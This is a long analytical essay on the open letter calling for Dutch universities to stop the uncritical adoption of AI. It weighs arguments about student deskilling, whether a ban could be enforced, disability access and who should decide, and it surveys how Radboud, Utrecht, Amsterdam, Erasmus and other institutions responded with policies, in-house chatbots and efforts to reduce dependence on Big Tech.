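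The signatories' best answer is that it depends on which part of the work the student hands over. Notes store facts for the student to think about, whereas a student who has a chatbot write the essay hands over the thinking too. A physics department can tolerate slow long division, but no department can be as tolerant of weak reasoning. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, take a position between those of the two letters. They think handing cognitive work to AI can keep people from learning skills and let existing skills decay, and that the risk depends on how people use it. They also suggest that basic mental abilities may hold up better than particular skills. The counter-letter concedes that students shouldn't rely on such aids too much.

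Ulrich Schimmack, the psychologist behind Replication Index, thinks using AI critically can build skills, and gives four examples. People who struggle with statistics can question a chatbot about their models. Students can argue with it to test conflicting ideas. They can also have it explain texts that specialists wrote for each other, as long as they then read the original. And academics who aren't native speakers of English can have it polish their prose.

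The evidence best supports the first example, since many of Li and colleagues' courses taught statistics or forecasting. Some of their instructors also built chatbots that questioned students or played a client, which resembles arguing with a chatbot, but the trial was too small to show which designs worked. Students in Fischer and colleagues' experiment kept reading a difficult text when they had an AI tutor, but the text was a textbook. In philosophy or history, working through a hard original is often the skill that the course teaches.

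Guest and colleagues' strong general reply is that a student must already know a good deal to use a chatbot critically. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (2026) concludes that people need certain skills to judge what AI produces, and that students who use AI uncritically may never acquire them. A game design student quoted by Wonkhe, a British higher education site, had made the same point, saying that learning the skill "from the ground up" means that "you can catch the AI better".

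If that is right, students should learn to do a task unaided before doing it with AI. This is a good reason to keep chatbots out of an introductory writing course, but a much weaker one to keep them out of a final-year project, where the student should be able to judge the output. Some advocates of critical use would agree about the order. Stephanie Smith Budhai and Marie Heath, who wrote a book on teaching with AI in schools, call the loss of foundational knowledge the biggest threat, according to Harvard University's *‘Deskilling’ is bad. This is worse* (2026).

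The ban covers student assignments, so it wouldn't stop Schimmack from using AI to polish the language of a journal article. But it would affect a student from Brazil or China who writes essays in English and competes with native speakers. A defender of the ban could reply that this student needs the practice most, and that lecturers can mark the ideas without penalising the grammar. Many lecturers will find that difficult, and if they fail, the student will get a lower mark.

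Using AI to polish prose can also lead to using it for larger revisions. The teacher who writes Cognitive Bleed spent more than an hour and a half of a writing workshop on five principles for good sentences, and showed examples of chatbots breaking them. Three of the four teams were still happy to let AI do all the revising.

### Whether a university could enforce a ban

Cognitive Bleed objects to a ban mainly on practical grounds. A university can keep cigarettes out of a classroom, but AI is already part of Word, Google and ordinary web searches, and students' use of it is often invisible. The newsletter compares a ban to telling foreign students ten years ago not to use Google Translate. It accepts that overuse harms learning in ways that are easy to miss, but would rather change assignments so that students earn marks for checking and comparing what AI produces.

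Guest and colleagues can answer that Microsoft's decision to add a chatbot to Word is part of what they are protesting. It would be odd if a company could make a rule unworkable by updating its software. Universities can also demand versions without these functions, as the letter asks. But students write most assignments on their own laptops, where the university can't switch them off, so a ban on AI in take-home work would rely largely on honesty. The Edinburgh Napier survey suggests that many students would comply, but they would then be competing for grades with students who used AI anyway.

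In *Banning student AI use will let original thinking flourish again*, Rogers (2026) argues that AI should be banned because threatening students with sanctions has had no effect on cheating. A ban that relied on the same sanctions would presumably have no effect either, so it would need to be supported by a different kind of assessment.

Egon Willighagen, a researcher at Maastricht University, makes this point in *AI Technologies in Academia* (2025). He urges readers to sign the letter, but says he agrees with the spirit of the ban and not its literal wording. Language models are good at producing narratives, so a written report no longer shows what a student knows about chemistry. He worries that a ban could distract universities from choosing better tests. He thinks lecturers who keep using essays as tests must exclude AI from the process. In *Trained to stop learning*, Dickinson and Marshall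 similarly conclude from research with British students that assessment design, more than AI policy, determines whether students use AI to learn or just to produce work.

The signatories could fairly say that an essay is practice as well as a test, and that moving the test to an exam hall doesn't make students practise at home. It does give them a reason to, since a student who let a chatbot write every essay will struggle in a supervised exam. This works less well for a thesis or a long research project, which can't be completed in a supervised exam, so the signatories' worry about that kind of work has no easy solution.

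Willighagen also notes that the letter never defines "AI". He looked in the EU's AI Act for help, but it is also vague about the line between machine learning and ordinary rule-based programs. The comparison with essay mills suggests that it would be better to define the ban by what a product does for the student. A university could forbid anything that does the part of an assignment the student is supposed to learn to do. A grammar checker would then be allowed for a physics report but not for an English test.

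Such a rule would also meet much of the counter-letter's objection about disability. Students could keep using software that reads text aloud or turns speech into writing, since it doesn't compose the essay. Some of the more than 100 American students who told the *Chronicle of Higher Education* about their AI use described it as a way to manage a learning disability, according to the University of Virginia's *These Students Use AI A Lot*. A harder case would be a student with a condition that makes planning difficult who asks a chatbot for an outline in a course that teaches planning. The university would then have to choose between access and the purpose of the exercise. The signatories' reading list includes an article about how makers of military technology exploit disabled people, but the letter doesn't mention accommodations, which is a real omission given that it asks for a general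 ban.

### Who should decide

Guest and colleagues complain that employers and software companies have made these decisions without staff or students. Li and colleagues' results lend this complaint some support, because the instructors who got good results chose for themselves what AI would do in their courses. The same results count against a uniform ban, which would have stopped some of those instructors from setting work with the tools they built.

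*The Mechanical Yes-Man* (2025) goes further, arguing that teachers can't guide students through critical AI literacy without engaging directly with the tools, and that those who retreat from AI "out of fear or principle" abdicate their role. The charge is unfair to Guest and colleagues, several of whom teach AI for a living. A lecturer can put a chatbot's answer on the screen and critique it with the class without letting students use one for homework.

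There is still a decent case for a common rule. A lecturer who alone forbids AI may seem old-fashioned, and students who face a different policy in every course can easily break one by mistake. Employers also read a degree as evidence that its holder can do certain things. Universities have a common rule on plagiarism but let each lecturer decide how much students may help one another on a particular assignment. They could likewise exclude AI from assignments unless a lecturer can say what students will learn from using it. Willighagen was pleasantly surprised to hear colleagues at Maastricht discuss when and how to use AI, "and by default not". This default would let the instructors in Li and colleagues' trial carry on, and it would require people who want to use AI to justify it, as Guest and colleagues think they should.

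## How universities responded

Radboud's executive board has not answered the open letter, according to Guest. In July 2026 she wrote on the page of *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* that a year seemed "a very long time for even a short reply". In mid-November, the page still had no news of a reply. Vox, the university's independent magazine, repeats her account in *Scientists critical of Radboud’s ‘in’to Languages’ AI courses* without a comment from the board. Other university boards and Universities of the Netherlands, the research universities' association, don't seem to have replied publicly either.

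Radboud nonetheless publicised the position paper, hosts van Rooij's critical AI literacy project and offered the summer school on resisting AI. It lists the press coverage in *The CAIL research project in the media* (2025). Suarez and Camerino were among the speakers at a lunchtime session in June 2026, which the university advertised with the paper as reading. This is consistent with the signatories' demand for academic freedom. But running a summer school doesn't let the critics choose the university's software or set its rules on assignments.

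Radboud University's page *Copilot Chat enhanced with access to up-to-date web information* is the closest thing to an official response on software. Radboud explains there that staff were requesting ChatGPT licences or buying their own, which put data at risk. It promotes Copilot Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, as "a safer interim step" until it has an alternative under its own control. It does not offer the full Microsoft 365 Copilot, partly because of the cost and partly because SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research, advised caution after a privacy assessment. Both are the kind of product the signatories object to. The page doesn't mention the open letter, and there is no evidence that the letter influenced Radboud's choice.

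The university has set nine interim rules in *Responsible engagement with generative AI* while it works on a campus-wide policy. One is to use generative AI only when it is really necessary, which many of the signatories could probably accept. But the university also recommends Copilot Chat for generating ideas, which few people need a chatbot to do, and for writing drafts.

### A dispute over writing courses

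Radboud in'to Languages, the university's language centre, sells a workshop on "Writing Smarter with Generative AI". Its advertisement promises better results in less time. Van Rooij told Vox magazine that people who take the course risk committing plagiarism, and Guest said the centre's staff are experts in language teaching, not AI.

The centre's director, Sylvia van der Weerden, replied that the courses are for staff and outside professionals, not students. She said they cover reliability, bias and privacy, and that the centre endorses critical AI literacy. She thinks the two sides don't differ greatly, but Van Rooij disagrees because her own project aims to help people resist AI.

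Van der Weerden's account of the course sounds reasonable. The advertisement is harder to defend, since it leads with speed and mentions the risks only later. The centre has to earn its own income, so it has a commercial reason to offer what customers want even if no AI company pays it.

Guest also told the magazine that in some courses, which she didn't name, almost half of the students fail because of AI-related fraud. Vox magazine's *The genie is out of the bottle* describes a survey in which only eight of 353 Radboud students said the university had caught them using AI without permission. Both figures could be right, because Guest was talking about the worst courses and students may not report being caught. In the same survey, one in six students and over a third of academics didn't know their programme's AI rules.

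Van Rooij argues in the same article against an outright ban on AI, because existing integrity rules already forbid people to claim a text they didn't write. This may be a retreat from the letter's ban on AI in assignments, or it may mean only that universities need no new prohibition. In the second case, the signatories are asking for less than it appears, because universities would only have to enforce the rules they have.

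### Dependence on American technology companies

Utrecht University's board did answer a related open letter. In *Open letter to the Executive University Board*, Meijer and van Dijck (2025) had asked it to aim to move away from Big Tech services within three years. Margot van der Starre replied for the board on 9 July 2025, the day after the organisers of the AI letter emailed theirs to Radboud.

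Meijer and van Dijck had adapted the *Open letter to the Executive Board of the Radboud University* (2025) by Jaap-Henk Hoepman, Bart Jacobs and Tamar Sharon. Staff at Maastricht also used a version, which the university's newspaper printed as *Open letter to the Executive Board* (2025). In May, van Rijswijk-Deij, van den Hooff and colleagues argued for the same cause in *Open brief over digitale autonomie van Nederlandse universiteiten* (2025), addressed to all the Dutch university boards and the main research bodies.

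They complain that universities can no longer work without Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Utrecht uses Microsoft for email, documents, video calls and storage, and even logging in depends on connections to the United States that the American government could cut. The US CLOUD Act lets American agencies demand data from American companies even when the servers are in Europe. In Computer Weekly's *Dutch universities call for reduced dependence on Big Tech*, José van Dijck said that ten years ago each of the fourteen universities had its own computing centre, and that only one is left. During the pandemic, universities needed online teaching at once and bought what the big companies had ready. Because one company's services work together, they are now difficult to replace one at a time.

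The campaign overlaps with the AI letter. Van Dijck objects that Copilot and Google's Gemini are becoming part of basic office software, and Hoepman was also among the AI letter's first 31 signatories. But university boards have been much more receptive to the campaign than to the AI letter. Van Dijck said that Utrecht's board shared the concerns immediately and that other universities responded positively. Universities of the Netherlands has since set up a committee to write a joint plan with SURF, according to Techzine's *Dutch universities form committee for digital autonomy*. Techzine attributes this to dependence on single suppliers, geopolitical risk and loss of control, and mentions pressure from parliament, so the staff letters may have had little to do with the committee. Radboud University reports some first steps that are small compared with a three-year exit, such as keeping its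 own backups of Microsoft data and making Fairphones its standard mobile phones.

The difference in reception isn't very surprising. University rectors had themselves warned about Big Tech in 2019, and staff can keep doing the same work after switching to another supplier's software. But the AI letter's signatories want people to stop doing something that many find useful.

### What an in-house chatbot solves

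Several universities have responded to worries about data by setting up chatbots of their own. Erasmus University Rotterdam gave its staff one in June 2025, as Erasmus Magazine's *In-house chatbot Erudite aims to lure EUR staff away from privacy drama* reports. Amsterdam followed on 1 September, according to the University of Amsterdam's *UvA launches its own AI chat* (2025), and Tilburg University later that year. Utrecht launched UU AI-Chat in September 2026. The universities mostly built the software around the model and not the model itself. The University of Amsterdam explains how its version works:

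1. A student or lecturer types a request and chooses a model.
2. The university's software removes or replaces details that identify the person.
3. It sends the request to the model, which runs either on SURF's computers or on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.
4. The answer comes back over an encrypted connection, and nobody uses the conversation to train a model.

This deals with one of the signatories' objections, that universities give away data that companies use to train their models. It also gives the university some control over what the chatbot will do. For example, Amsterdam lets a historian paste in a racist pamphlet for analysis but stops the model from writing slurs itself.

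It is less clear how well the arrangement protects data from the American government. Amsterdam relies on Microsoft's commitment to process European data only within the EU, and says that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see the conversations. Meijer and van Dijck argue that storing data in Europe offers no legal protection against the CLOUD Act. Removing names from requests helps, but a request can still contain a whole unpublished manuscript.

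The University of Amsterdam also remains a customer of technology companies. *Academic Freedom and Digital Autonomy* (2025), a working paper from the University of Groningen, distinguishes economic dependence from data dependence. An in-house chatbot mainly reduces data dependence. Amsterdam can switch between models, so it is less tied to one supplier than a university that buys ChatGPT directly. But it gets OpenAI's models through Microsoft, and the suppliers can change them. Hemmer reports in *UvA investigates impact of AI watermarks on its own chatbot* that Amsterdam had to investigate the effects of invisible markers that AI companies were adding to generated text to comply with European law.

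Bergshoeff reports in *Meer digitale autonomie* (2026) that Utrecht presents its chatbot as a contribution to digital autonomy. It runs on European servers that the university controls, and students and staff can use it for free. But it relies on paid versions of ChatGPT, along with models from the French company Mistral and from SURF. Utrecht University warns users in its *Disclaimer UU AI-Chat* that the chatbot may invent references, reproduce bias and draw on copyrighted training material, all of which the signatories object to.

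An in-house chatbot does nothing about deskilling, and students may feel more entitled to have it write their essays because the university supplied it. A fair argument for free access is that it stops students with money from having a better chatbot than everyone else, but this equality doesn't help any of them learn to write.

American universities have used the same design. In January 2025, the University of Rochester released a version of ChatGPT licensed from OpenAI through Microsoft. Privacy was one of its main reasons, according to Campus Times' *New UR chatbot released with more features expected in coming weeks* (2025). Unlike the Dutch universities, Rochester is subject to American law, so buying from an American company doesn't expose it to a foreign government.

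### Policies, pilots and speeches

Dutch universities disagree about which products are acceptable. Radboud allows staff to use only Copilot Chat. Utrecht University discourages Copilot in its *Conditions of use of AI tools by teachers and educational support staff*. The University of Twente began a trial of Microsoft's Copilot365 with 250 employees in September 2026. Its IT department thought it "better to facilitate it safely and responsibly" than to forbid it, as the university's news site reports in *First UT staff to start using Copilot365 AI*.

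The universities also differ on marking. Utrecht forbids using its chatbot to assess student work, even without giving a grade. At Erasmus, teams are experimenting with AI to help lecturers with grading and feedback, according to *AI@EUR* (2026), an account of the university-wide AI programme by ECDA, the university's data analytics centre.

The universities have scrutinised the privacy and security of AI products in some detail, and their conclusions differ. They seem to have looked much less closely at whether a product helps students learn. Twente's new policy leaves that question to each programme and doesn't specify what students may do. In ter Denge's *Vijf vragen over het nieuwe AI-beleid* (2026), Wiebke Eberhardt, the university's head of policy, said that learning goals vary too much for one rule. The policy gives lecturers room to exclude AI but leaves them to defend that decision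 on their own.

Guersenzvaig and Monett (2026), in *Resisting Enchantment and Determinism*, criticise this kind of policy. They analysed around forty guidelines, mostly from European universities, and identified nine recurring patterns, including talk of inevitability and exaggerated claims about the technology. They call it "responsible realism" when a university admits the harms of commercial AI, promotes it anyway and leaves individual users to limit the damage. Monett also co-wrote the position paper, so the study isn't independent support for it. The two researchers chose just over thirty passages to illustrate the patterns, so the selection can't show how common each one is.

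Their description fits parts of Utrecht's disclaimer well. The university lists the chatbot's faults and then makes users responsible for checking its answers. But Utrecht also limits some harms itself by banning whole categories of use, such as screening job applicants and detecting student fraud.

The clearest sign of how ordinary AI use has become on university boards comes from Erasmus University in Rotterdam. In October 2026 Erasmus Magazine ran five speeches and 87 LinkedIn posts by the board's three members through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Bergshoeff (2026) reports in *Steeds meer AI in teksten van bestuurder en rector Erasmus Universiteit* that Pangram estimated three of the speeches to be more than half AI-written. It gave 60% for the president's address at the opening of the academic year and 100% for a speech by the rector, Jantine Schuit,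 at the start of a series of dialogues on academic freedom.

These percentages call for some caution, since VU Amsterdam considers AI detectors unreliable and tells its staff not to use them. But the university confirmed that its communications department regularly uses AI for speeches and posts. A spokesperson, Annika Heerekop, said AI was only an aid and did not generate complete texts. Schuit said using it saved a lot of time and that she always read the texts first and sometimes changed them. Nobody broke a rule, and leaders have long had speechwriters. Still, students short of time could give the same reason for using a chatbot, and the board will find it awkward to tell them that saving time isn't a good enough reason.

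In November 2026 Radboud's national education lab for AI, NOLAI, recruited Vincent Aleven, who studies AI in education at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Tholen (2026), in *Hoogleraar AI uit de Verenigde Staten maakt overstap naar Radboud Universiteit*, reports that the appointment comes through a €50 million government fund for attracting scientists from abroad. This investment in AI doesn't count against the universities, because public money avoids the conflict of interest that the signatories see in industry funding, and universities badly need more research on what AI does to learning.

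### Debate and proposals for stricter limits

The University of Amsterdam came closest to holding the debate that Guest and colleagues want. In November 2025 it invited randomly selected students and staff to discuss generative AI with deans and members of the executive board. Felienne Hermans, a co-author of the position paper, was the guest speaker. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Summary University Forum* (2025), most participants thought AI was here to stay and that students would need it at work, while Hermans and some others wanted the university to actively discourage it. Participants broadly agreed that AI endangers academic integrity.

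The participants recommended that students and staff help write the policy, and that students be able to choose whether to use AI. Both recommendations match the complaint about consent. However, some participants thought the university had already taken a position by launching its chatbot two months earlier.

Two law lecturers, van Laarhoven and van Vugt, have proposed a stricter rule, under which Dutch law faculties would forbid generative AI unless a joint committee finds that a particular use is demonstrably valuable and responsible. They first proposed this in the newspaper *NRC* on 2 July 2025, five days after the date of the open letter. Their later article, *GenAI aan rechtenfaculteiten* (2025), repeats the proposal, quotes the letter and cites the position paper.

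They mainly argue that law consists of language, so a lawyer has to notice small differences in wording. A student who reads only a chatbot's summary gets no practice at this. They add that it hardly matters whether the summary is correct, because students need to put in the hours and make the mistakes themselves. They compare relying on summaries to taking driving lessons in a self-driving car. Better AI would therefore do fairly little to weaken their argument. It would be weaker if lawyers no longer needed to read closely, which some critics seem to expect because they see AI as the future of legal practice.

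Van Laarhoven and van Vugt complain that many readers mistook the proposal for an absolute ban. It is more flexible than the open letter, because a lecturer with a good idea for using AI could apply to the committee for an exception. Its effect would depend on the committee, since a slow or hostile one could in practice impose a ban and a generous one would change little.

A blog post from the Science Faction, a group in the University of Groningen's council, takes a middle position. Its author uses AI but feels hypocritical about it, and thinks students with ethical objections have every right to refuse, just as nobody would make a vegetarian eat a steak in class. The author opposes both adopting AI wholesale and ignoring it, and wants small experiments that the university monitors and can reverse. Cost is another reason for caution, because suppliers have begun to charge by the amount of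 text a model processes. The post cites an estimate that a $200 subscription had been buying about $2,180 worth of use, so a university that builds its teaching around cheap AI could face a much larger bill later.

Groningen's council has also had some influence on policy. In *Consent on the AI Network proposal* (2026), the Science Faction thanked the board for the chance to work together on revising a plan for an AI network, and said the planners had been open to questions about their assumptions. Such councils let staff and students be heard before a university decides, which an open letter can't guarantee.

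In Belgium, Tim Brys, who has a doctorate in AI, argued in the newspaper *De Standaard* that universities should consider keeping AI at a distance until better tools exist. He relies on a report from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, whose researchers interviewed hundreds of people in fifty countries and reviewed four hundred studies. They concluded that the risks of AI in education currently outweigh the benefits. Unlike the open letter, Brys describes a product he thinks universities could accept: a chatbot that runs on a local server, draws on reliable sources and challenges students instead of answering them obediently.
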